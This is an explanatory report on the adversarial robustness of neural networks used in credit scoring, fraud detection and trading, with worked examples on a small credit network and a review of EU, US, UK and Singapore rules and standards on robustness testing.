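# Robustness Compliance of Neural Networks in Financial Decisions: Requirements, Attack Tests and Certification

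## How a small change in an application can flip a lending decision

A decision-making model is robust if a small change in its input does not change its decision. Robustness compliance means showing that a model is as robust as the law, a supervisor or the firm's own policy requires. In finance, the question arises mainly for neural networks, which are programs that turn a list of numbers into a score through many small multiplications and additions, using constants that engineers have fitted to past cases. Lenders use them to judge credit applications, payment firms use them to stop suspicious transactions, and some traders use them to place orders.

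Lenders vary in how they use neural networks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. Those banks relied mainly on decision trees for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly to combat fraud. The supervisors warned against generalising from so few banks. A person usually makes the credit decision using the score, although ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that some banks automate small retail loans. The digital bank Nubank already uses a neural network called nuFormer in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025). The model's final layers combine a customer's transaction history and 291 other data fields into one default-risk score.

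### From application to decision

A lender turns a risk score into a decision by setting a threshold, so two almost identical firms may fall on either side of it and only one gets the loan. *DefaultGNN* (2026) presents a neural network for predicting company defaults. In work with a rating agency, it adds the network's score to the agency's existing one and simulates a lender that approves every firm whose predicted risk falls below a threshold. Adding the score raised the approval rate for companies from 51.57 to 58.52 per cent, so the decision changed for at least about seven firms in a hundred.

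A network with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. The inputs are an applicant's income, x, and card utilisation, y, the share of the credit-card limit that the applicant has drawn. The lender first scales both to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value in the range and dividing by the width of the range. Suppose that incomes run from zero to $100,000 and utilisation from zero to 100 per cent. An income of $60,000 then becomes 0.6, and a utilisation of 40 per cent becomes 0.4. From these the network computes:

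```
h1 = max(0, 2x − y)
h2 = max(0, x + y − 0.5)
score = h1 − h2 − 0.1
```

The lender approves the loan when the score is 0 or above. The weights are the numbers that multiply the inputs. In h1, income has a weight of 2 and utilisation a weight of −1. The function max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without it, the network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

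| Applicant | Income x | Utilisation y | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as filed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | approve |
| A, altered | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.04 | refuse |
| B, as filed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | refuse |
| B, altered | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.02 | approve |

Applicant A loses the loan if the file shows an income of $52,000 instead of $60,000 and credit utilisation of 48 per cent instead of 40. Applicant B gets a loan by reporting utilisation of 44 per cent instead of 50, while income stays the same. Any such change to an input is a perturbation, whatever its cause. If someone makes the change deliberately to flip the decision, the altered application is an adversarial example.

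The gradient shows which input needs the smallest change to flip the decision, because it gives the rate at which the score changes as each input increases. Near A and B, both ReLU units are active, so the three formulas simplify to score = x − 2y + 0.4 and the gradient is (1, −2). An increase in utilisation (y) therefore lowers the score twice as much as an equal increase in income (x) raises it. B could reach the cut-off with $10,000 more income or with five percentage points less utilisation.

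Scaling also determines how large a "small" change is in dollars. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses 396,030 loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. The borrowers' median income is $64,000 and the highest is $8,706,582. If that full range were scaled to 0–1, a step of 0.01 would be about $87,000, more than most of the borrowers earn in a year. Niewzwaag and colleagues filtered out implausible values before scaling. Anyone told that a model withstands changes of 0.1 still needs to know how many dollars 0.1 represents.

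### Why many tiny changes add up

With two inputs the changes have to be fairly large, 0.08 on each for A. Credit models often have dozens or hundreds of inputs, and there much smaller changes can be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the reason, with image recognition in mind. Take a score that is a plain weighted sum of n inputs, and let each input move by at most ε (epsilon), the budget. To push the score down as far as it will go, lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the terms then pull the same way and nothing cancels:

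```
largest shift = ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)
```

The limit on the change to each input, ε, stays the same as inputs are added, but the sum in the brackets grows. With ε = 0.05, small changes to a hundred inputs with weights of 0.1 can move the score by 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each input contributes at most 0.005. A drop of that size would put even an applicant who scores 0.4, double A's score, below the cut-off of 0.

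The formula also applies to A. The absolute values of the slopes 1 and −2 sum to 3, so a budget of 0.08 can lower the score by 0.24, from 0.2 to the −0.04 in the table. Dividing the distance to the cut-off by the sum of the slopes' absolute values gives the budget at which a decision stops being safe. This is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, for A and about 0.033 for B.

Small changes can also flip the decisions of models that are not neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a type of linear model often used in traditional credit scorecards, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction determined by the signs of the model's weights, it misclassified 99 per cent.

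Random noise usually shifts the score far less than a worst-case change of the same size. If each of the hundred inputs above is independently off by 0.05, upwards or downwards with equal probability, the errors mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.05 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth of the worst case. In the small network, if A's two inputs are each off by 0.08 in either direction, only one of the four possible combinations changes A's approval to a refusal. A lender who tests a model by adding random noise will therefore overestimate its robustness.

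It is less certain how far the linear argument applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks behave very linearly because they were designed to be easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this from a direct test on image networks. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions, more than a path in a random direction did. So the formula is exact for a weighted sum, but for a ReLU network it is exact only if no unit switches on or off along the way. A unit can switch on even in the small network. At income 0.3 and utilisation 0.15, h2 is zero and the score is 0.35. The slope for utilisation there is −1, so the predicted score after a 0.1 rise in utilisation is 0.25. The true score is 0.20, because h2 switches on halfway. An estimate from the gradient at one point can therefore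 understate the danger, and the error can be much larger in a network with hundreds of units.

### Error, honest change, misreporting and attack

The network receives only numbers, and B's 0.44 can come about in quite different ways.

The small change may be a mistake. Akana and Lee (2025), in *How Well Do Survey Self-Reports Align with Administrative Data?*, asked 1,750 US consumers about their debts and matched the answers to their credit records. For total balances on general-purpose credit cards, 58.7 per cent chose the band that matched their record, 25.5 per cent chose too low a band and 15.8 per cent too high a one, with no loan at stake. On a card limit of $10,000, B's six percentage points are $600, about a quarter of one of the survey's $2,500 bands. The errors also lean towards lower debt, which helps an applicant, so the coin-toss picture of random error is somewhat too optimistic.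 Taking the balance from a credit bureau avoids errors of memory, but credit reports contain mistakes too. In a study more than a decade old, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, found that one consumer in five had a mistake in at least one of their three main credit reports. For 5 per cent of consumers, the mistakes could have meant worse terms on products such as car loans.

B may really have paid off $600 of card debt, in which case the lender ought to act on the lower figure. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, say that an applicant improves if an action changes the real outcome, such as the chance of repayment, and games the system if it changes only the prediction. Gaming need not involve a lie. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines it as using methods that are within the rules but bring an unintended advantage. An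 example would be paying down a card the day before the lender checks and drawing on it again the day after. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, let a single action be partly cosmetic and partly a real gain in creditworthiness.

A small change in an application may be a lie, such as an overstated income. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2015) compared the income growth reported on US mortgage applications with the growth the tax authority recorded in the same zip codes. The two rose and fell together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005, when the correlation dropped to zero for mortgages outside the market of the government-sponsored housing agencies. Mian and Sufi concluded that the incomes stated on applications from low-credit-score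 areas in those years should not be taken as true.

The number may also come from a computed attack, which uses the model's gradient, or its outputs for many trial applications, to find which fields to change and by how much. The worst-case formula applies in full here, because the attacker picks the one combination of signs that a chance error would rarely hit. An ordinary liar tends to change the obvious field, but the attacker can spread the change over every mutable feature (any input that an applicant or attacker can influence) in amounts too small to notice.

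*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts an altered input as an adversarial example only if its true class has stayed the same. By that standard, it is correct to approve B if B has really paid down the debt and is now more likely to repay. But the network receives the same input whether the reported 0.44 is true or false. If the lender makes it refuse B at every utilisation between 0.44 and 0.56, it will also refuse a B who has really paid down the debt. Miller and colleagues write that a model built to resist gaming can become too conservative, and harm the people it is used to assess, if its design ignores real improvement. The lender can separate the two cases by checking the document behind the reported figure.

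All of these changes reach the network when it makes a decision. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes deliberate ones as evasion and separates them from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training, for instance by altering the data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects financial examples of poisoning, such as false labels in fraud data and planted records that move a credit model's decision boundary a little each time the lender retrains it. Poisoning changes the network itself and calls for other defences. Robustness to input changes concerns a network that is already trained.

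### The first study in finance

Early work on adversarial examples dealt largely with images. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) believed their paper, *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, was the first to study attacks and defences for deep learning in financial services. They used 421,095 loan applications submitted to LendingClub in 2015. The platform graded each applicant from A, with interest of 5 to 8 per cent, to G, with 25 to 29 per cent, and a step to the next grade could change the rate by two to five percentage points. LendingClub's model was secret, so the researchers trained a stand-in to reproduce its grades from 44 continuous and 6 discrete inputs. The stand-in had the same parts as the two-input network above, with ReLU layers of 100 and 60 units, and matched the platform's grade in 94.46 per cent of test cases.

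Sarkar and colleagues then altered the 44 continuous inputs. An average change of 1.3 per cent per input made the network misgrade 95 per cent of the applications. They also tried a cruder method that needs no gradient, in which they found the most influential input by trial and changed only that one. It was the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, and small changes to it often changed the grade. They remarked that an applicant could do the same by rounding. For example, someone who earns $58,800 and writes $60,000 lowers the ratio by 2 per cent.

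The 95 per cent figure covers changes of grade, which are easier to cause than a change from refusal to approval because seven grades have more boundaries to cross. It includes changes in either direction, and in the example that the study prints, the applicant falls from A to B and would pay more. Sarkar and colleagues ran these attacks on applications from the training set, and the inputs they altered included the FICO credit score, which no applicant can simply rewrite. The figure shows how sensitive such a network can be, but it is weak evidence of how many LendingClub borrowers could have got a better rate by altering their applications.

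Sarkar and colleagues also tried to make the network more robust by retraining it on altered applications, giving more weight each round to the type of alteration it handled worst. The share of applications it graded correctly under the worst type rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

They said the main task for later work was to determine which inputs people can really change. Eight years later, Niewzwaag and colleagues returned to LendingClub data with a model that predicts whether a borrower repays. Their attacks could change only annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, the purpose of the loan and the zip code. These attacks did less damage than attacks that could change every input.

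## What financial rules require of a model's robustness

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most explicit legal duty on robustness that a lender faces. It covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and it applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore that model's provider. Supervisors in the United States, Britain and Singapore rely instead on guidance about models in general. The American guidance became much less detailed in April 2026.

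### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to build high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The EU AI Act does not define robustness or consistent performance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that consistency could mean low variance in a robustness measure over time, but add that the tolerable variance depends on the context. This matters to a lender that retrains its model every quarter, because each new version may shift the cut-off slightly.

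Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore expect the vendor to make some statement about the model's robustness, but the vendor can choose the metric.

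Paragraphs 4 and 5 contain the two duties of resilience.

| | Paragraph 4: robustness | Paragraph 5: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the trouble | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", through solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
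| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Examples in the article | Backup plans; control of feedback loops | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality |

Paragraph 4 covers a clerk's typing error that takes applicant A below the cut-off, while paragraph 5 covers applicant B using the model's gradient to work out which fields to falsify. The network's arithmetic is the same in both cases. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to attacks like B's "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity, so a bank's data scientists and lawyers can easily misunderstand each other.

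Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act sets a stricter standard for accidents than for attacks. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what outsiders try. Even under the "as resilient as possible" standard, providers may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance robustness against the other requirements, and leave some residual risk if it is acceptable. A lender would have a weak case if it could easily have made its model withstand common typing errors but did not. Its case would be stronger if the only way to do so was to misjudge many more borrowers.

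Both duties apply to the whole system, and the network is only one part of it. Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring a separate assessment of each component, which the provider then uses to work out how the system performs overall. In B's case, the system includes the lender's check of the stated card utilisation against a credit bureau's record. A network that changes its decision at 0.44 may be acceptable in a system that rarely lets a false 0.44 through. The check doesn't help A if the bureau's record is wrong.

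Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. A lender sees repayments only from people it has approved, so a model that keeps learning from its own approvals can drift even if no one tampers with its inputs.

### Whether a dishonest applicant is an "unauthorised third party"

The Act does not define this phrase, and no court has applied it because the duty is not yet in force. An applicant who overstates income is presumably a third party, being neither the provider nor the lender, but it is harder to say whether that applicant is "unauthorised".

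If authorisation meant only permission to use the system, paragraph 5's express mention of adversarial examples would cover little more than an intruder who alters somebody else's application. Adversarial examples normally enter a system through its ordinary input channel, and this narrow reading would exclude anyone allowed to submit an input. The applicant would be an authorised user, however false the figures, because the lender invites the applicant to fill in the form. The misreport would then fall under paragraph 4, which mentions errors and inconsistencies arising from "interaction with natural persons", or under neither paragraph.

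A broader reading applies "unauthorised" to the alteration. The lender has authorised B to apply for a loan but not to falsify the application. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), fits this reading better. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", and it classes typing crafted instructions into a system and copying a model through repeated queries as attacks. Anyone with ordinary access can do either. A draft standard cannot settle the meaning of a statute, but it shows how some specialists understand the threat.

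Even then, a plain lie may fall outside paragraph 5, which concerns people who exploit "system vulnerabilities". When B writes 44 per cent instead of 50 and the network approves, the network has treated 44 per cent as the lender intended. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by replacing the model with fixed rules written by people and seeing whether the weakness disappears. A rule that approves everyone below 45 per cent would also approve B, so on this test B has exploited the lender's failure to check the figure, which is not specific to AI. Unchecked data may still count as a vulnerability of the system as a whole, in which case the general duty in paragraph 5 would apply but its list of AI-specific measures would not.

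Paragraph 5 most clearly covers the computed attack, and most clearly excludes an applicant who pays down a card the day before the lender checks and reports the balance truthfully. Whether it covers an applicant who simply lies is disputed. This matters in practice because only paragraph 4 expressly counts organisational measures, such as having staff check payslips. A lender that tests for both error and manipulation, and also checks documents, has little need to settle the question.

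### Credit scoring is covered and fraud detection is not

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or to establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It does not cover models that score companies, such as DefaultGNN, or trading models, which the annex does not list. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but it never exempts systems that profile people, as personal credit scoring systems do.

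The exception for fraud looks odd to a tester. Most people apply for a loan a few times in their lives, whereas a fraud ring can send thousands of small payments to learn which ones a bank stops. Article 15 does not cover fraud detection, where attackers have the strongest motive and where the 13 banks in the European supervisors' workshops had most of their neural networks.

The Act's purpose partly explains the fraud exception. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a criminal who evades a fraud model mostly costs the bank money. This explanation is weaker for false alarms, which can lock an honest customer out of an account. A network that estimates default risk and also flags suspicious applications is harder to classify, and a lender would be unwise to assume that the exception covers it.

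Other EU rules do cover fraud and trading models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, payment firms and investment firms since January 2025. All but the smallest must test every computer system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year, and a bank's fraud filter would normally be one of these systems. DORA's list of suitable tests includes vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration testing, but not a search for adversarial examples. A bank could include one as a scenario, but it could also complete the required testing without trying to get a fraudulent payment past the network by changing the payment's details.

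EU payment rules set numerical limits on fraud rates rather than on model robustness. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a payment firm may skip the second identity check on a low-risk online card payment of up to €500 only if its fraud rate for such payments is at most 0.01 per cent. For payments up to €100, the ceiling is 0.13 per cent. If criminals learn to evade the firm's fraud model and push the rate above the ceiling, the firm loses the exemption, even if the model passed its robustness tests.

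Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms before use and review them every year. In the stress test, a firm must run its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. This tests load and would not reveal whether a few planted orders could make a neural network trade the wrong way.

### The new date and the systems already in use

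Providers were originally due to comply with Article 15 from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including credit scoring. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

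A credit model already in service on that date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so one installation before that date is enough to exempt later ones. If a vendor lawfully supplies a scoring system to one bank in 2027, it may supply the same system to others in 2029 without an Article 15 assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

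For lenders, an important question is whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Retraining gives a network new weights and may change its decisions in borderline cases, but its inputs, layers and purpose can stay the same. Neither the amended Article 111 nor the recital that explains it settles the question. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older model never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to it. Until someone clarifies this, a bank has an incentive to put its model into service before December 2027 and to describe later changes as maintenance.

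### The standards that are meant to supply the detail

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and cited in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system complies. This presumption is especially valuable in credit scoring, where the provider assesses its own conformity without needing outside approval.

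The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards for the Act by April 2025. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the one on quality management, EN 18286, as published. Work on the robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, began only on 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties take effect, and no draft has come out, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. Robustness was earlier combined with accuracy in a single project, prEN 18229-2, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) dates to May 2025. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, still refers readers to that joint project.

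To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) now skip the formal vote on a draft standard if its public enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further along. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, and is meant to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. Its testing chapter covers the choice of relevant adversarial attacks, test design and execution, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. CEN and CENELEC say the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. They let providers substitute other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice. They do not guarantee protection against every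 attack.

Two international documents deal specifically with neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove a robustness property mathematically. ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical methods and reached full draft stage in December 2025. Under this draft, an organisation first describes the domain in which it will use the network and the perturbations it expects there. Before any test, it sets a threshold for the share of failures and justifies it in writing. It then tests each perturbation alone where possible, followed by meaningful combinations, and calls the network robust if the share of failures stays below the threshold. For adversarial robustness, the tester uses gradient-based attacks and measures the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation.

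This is close to a procedure that a lender could use, although most of the draft's examples involve speech, images or text. The organisation has to set the maximum perturbation and the failure rate that it will accept.

### The United States: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on how banks should manage the risk of relying on models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), developers should test a model to show that it is "accurate, robust, and stable". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same guidance in 2017. The passage in its copy closest to the subject of this report recommends that banks, where appropriate, alter inputs slightly and check that the outputs change no more than expected, since a much larger change may mean the model is unstable (FDIC, 2024). It also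 recommends changing several inputs at once to find interactions that are not obvious.

The small network shows why that recommendation matters. If only A's income drops by 0.08, the score falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and A keeps the loan. If only utilisation rises by 0.08, the score falls to 0.04 and A still keeps it. If both change together, the score falls to −0.04 and the lender refuses, so a validator who changed one field at a time would have passed this decision.

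SR 11-7 did not, however, require an attack test. A bank could satisfy the passage with a few trial changes, without searching for the worst combination or considering an opponent. SR 11-7 did require management to have a plan for bad results, such as modifying the model or limiting its use.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance omits the passage on small input changes. It mentions tests on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparisons of alternative assumptions, data quality checks, back-testing and outlier analysis, but not sensitivity analysis or adversarial testing. It also drops the expectation that banks review each model at least once a year. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion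 in assets.

The guidance has little legal force. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote says they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank whose credit network failed under small input changes could face such action, but the examiner would have to base the case on the harm because the guidance sets no test.

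SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-moving, but still covers other AI models, including ordinary credit-scoring networks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and its 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

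The same bulletin stated that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Over the following months, the publicly reported activity was in examinations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report of 12 June, described regulators asking banks about AI during routine visits. A few days later Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, wrote that regulators had signalled that generative and agentic AI were changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that in September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Later that month Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have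 a good template for regulating AI*, noted that recent federal guidance had stopped short of rules.

OCC (2026) also published a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". It covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, with separate sections on testing and cybersecurity. Such a framework can influence what examiners look for, so it may matter more to a bank in practice than the wording of SR 26-2.

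### Britain and Singapore

The British text is closer to the old American one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should set clear criteria for a model's quality and use sensitivity analysis to find the conditions under which it performs acceptably. Each bank should define acceptable performance, and its independent validators should challenge that definition. SS1/23 covers all kinds of models, including fraud-detection networks and credit scores.

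The Monetary Authority of Singapore released its proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* for consultation in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate each system's risk, and apply controls throughout its life, including testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. Unlike Annex III, the proposal does not distinguish between credit and fraud systems. Institutions would again choose their own tests and thresholds.

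### Why the numbers are left to the firm

No rule in force on either side of the Atlantic specifies how large an input change a model must withstand or what share of its decisions must stay the same under such changes. Neither do the British principles or the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 will have no legal effect until the standard is final and the Commission has cited it.

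There are good reasons why the law sets no perturbation budget. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable, against which perturbations, and in what environment. A lender that takes incomes from payroll records, for example, faces different errors from one that lets applicants type them in. A statutory budget of 0.05 would also let income change by $5,000 on the small network's scale but by more than $400,000 on the unfiltered LendingClub scale. A figure fixed in law would become outdated quickly, and developers might train their models to withstand only that much.

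A firm that sets its own budget can influence the failure rate it reports. With a budget of 0.03, neither A's decision nor B's can flip, so the small network's failure rate is zero. With 0.05, B's flips and the rate is 50 per cent. With 0.07, both flip and the rate is 100 per cent. The lender can report any of these figures without changing the model, so a supervisor cannot rank lenders that each use their own budget. Nolte and colleagues add that a model may look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another. Tamponi and colleagues warn that generic standards lead to arbitrary choices and leave providers with the burden of interpreting them.

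The ISO draft partly addresses the problem by requiring the organisation to set and justify its threshold in advance. This prevents a firm from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but the firm can still choose a lenient one.

Financial rules give numbers for quantities that have a common unit, such as fraud rates and trading messages. The message test is the more useful precedent because it sets a multiple of the firm's own recent peak, which adapts the level to each firm without letting the firm choose it. A rule for credit models could work similarly, for example by tying the budget to the errors that a lender finds when it checks stated incomes against documents. Tamponi and colleagues propose a framework that could include such a rule. General standards would set the principles and terms, and standards for each domain would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice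 of tests. Nobody has yet written a domain standard for credit, so each lender has to translate "appropriate" into dollars and percentages itself.

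## Turning the requirement into a property that can be checked

A lender translates "appropriate" into dollars and percentages by writing a specification, the property that its model must satisfy. The work has six steps:

1. Work out who can alter each input field.
2. Mark the mutable features.
3. List the domain constraints, the rules that every valid financial record obeys.
4. Set a budget for each mutable feature.
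5. State what must stay the same.
6. Set the pass mark and name the population of cases it covers.

Together, the fields, rules and budgets define the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an application that the lender uses to judge the model.

### Who can alter each field

A borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records or the lender's internal scores. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) encodes this as a mask, a row of ones and zeros that holds fixed every field the attacker cannot change.

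Researchers disagree about which inputs an attack should be allowed to change, even on the same data. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lets attacks change 28 of its 47 LendingClub inputs and fixes the 19 that the platform controls. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacks change only six fields. The counts are not fully comparable, because the 47 inputs include a separate one for each category of a field. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) treats 28 of 33 fields in a set of home-loan applications as changeable, including credit scores from outside agencies. An applicant can raise such a score by "piggybacking", or paying someone with a good record to share a credit account.

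A field that no applicant can alter may still be wrong, as bureau records sometimes are. The lender therefore needs one list of fields for error and another for manipulation. For a consumer loan they might look like this:

| Field | Error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | can be wrong | applicant can alter it |
| Card utilisation, from a bureau | can be wrong | fixed, except by paying down the card |
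| Loan purpose | clerk may pick the wrong category | applicant can alter it |
| Instalment | follows from the loan terms | follows from the loan terms |
| Years as a customer | lender's own record | fixed |

The lists affect the result as much as the budget does. If both of applicant A's fields can change, the approval is safe up to a change of 0.067 in each, or about $6,700 of income and 6.7 percentage points of utilisation. If only utilisation can change, the safe radius is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If only income can change, it is 0.20, or $20,000, so A's approval can withstand three times as much error in income when the lender can rule out errors in utilisation.

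### Rules that an altered record must still obey

A slightly altered image is still an image, but a slightly altered loan record may describe an impossible loan. With a monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, the instalment must satisfy:

```
instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)
```

A loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,800, the instalment in the record must change to $325.50. If the record still showed $332.14, a simple check would reject it before the network scored it.

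The lender should recalculate the instalment whenever the loan terms change and give it no budget of its own. A separate budget could restrict another field without anyone noticing. In this example, a $5 limit on the instalment would let the loan amount move by only about $150, even if its own budget allowed more. The check also needs a tolerance of half a cent, because lenders round instalments.

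Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relationships of this kind in the LendingClub data. They write each rule as a comparison between arithmetic expressions or as a list of permitted values, and join rules with "and" or "or". A rule may refer to a field's original value, so a lender can state that a count of past defaults may rise but not fall. They set each field's limits to the lowest and highest values in the training data. Such limits are weak if the data contain outliers, such as the $8.7 million income in LendingClub's records. Niewzwaag and colleagues warn that unconstrained changes easily create unrealistic applicants and confound claims about robustness.

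Categories need their own rule. A network usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, called a one-hot code. If the possible loan purposes are a car, home improvement and debt consolidation, a car loan is (1, 0, 0). An attack designed for images might turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0), which does not represent any purpose. Zeng and colleagues repair such a row by setting its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. But if each entry can change by at most 0.1, the original entry stays the largest, so the repair always restores the original purpose and the test covers no other. A lender should instead list the swaps an applicant could make and count each swap as one change, even though it alters two entries.

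Whole-number fields cause a similar problem. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) rounds them after each alteration. If an attack raises the number of open accounts from 7 to 7.4, rounding cancels the change, but if it raises the number to 7.6, rounding produces 8, which exceeds a budget of 0.6. Setting the budget in whole steps avoids both outcomes.

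### Measuring the size of a change

A norm combines the changes to several fields into one number. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines the four usual norms, and A has a different safe radius under each.

| Norm | What it measures | A's safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any single field | 0.067 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance (root of the summed squares) | 0.089 |
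| ℓ1 | Total of all changes | 0.10 |
| ℓ0 | Number of fields changed | 0 |

Under ℓ1, the most damaging change puts the whole budget into utilisation, where the slope is steeper. ℓ0 limits the number of fields that change but not the size of each change, so A can lose the loan if utilisation alone rises above 50 per cent. With a budget of 0.08, A passes under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but fails under ℓ∞.

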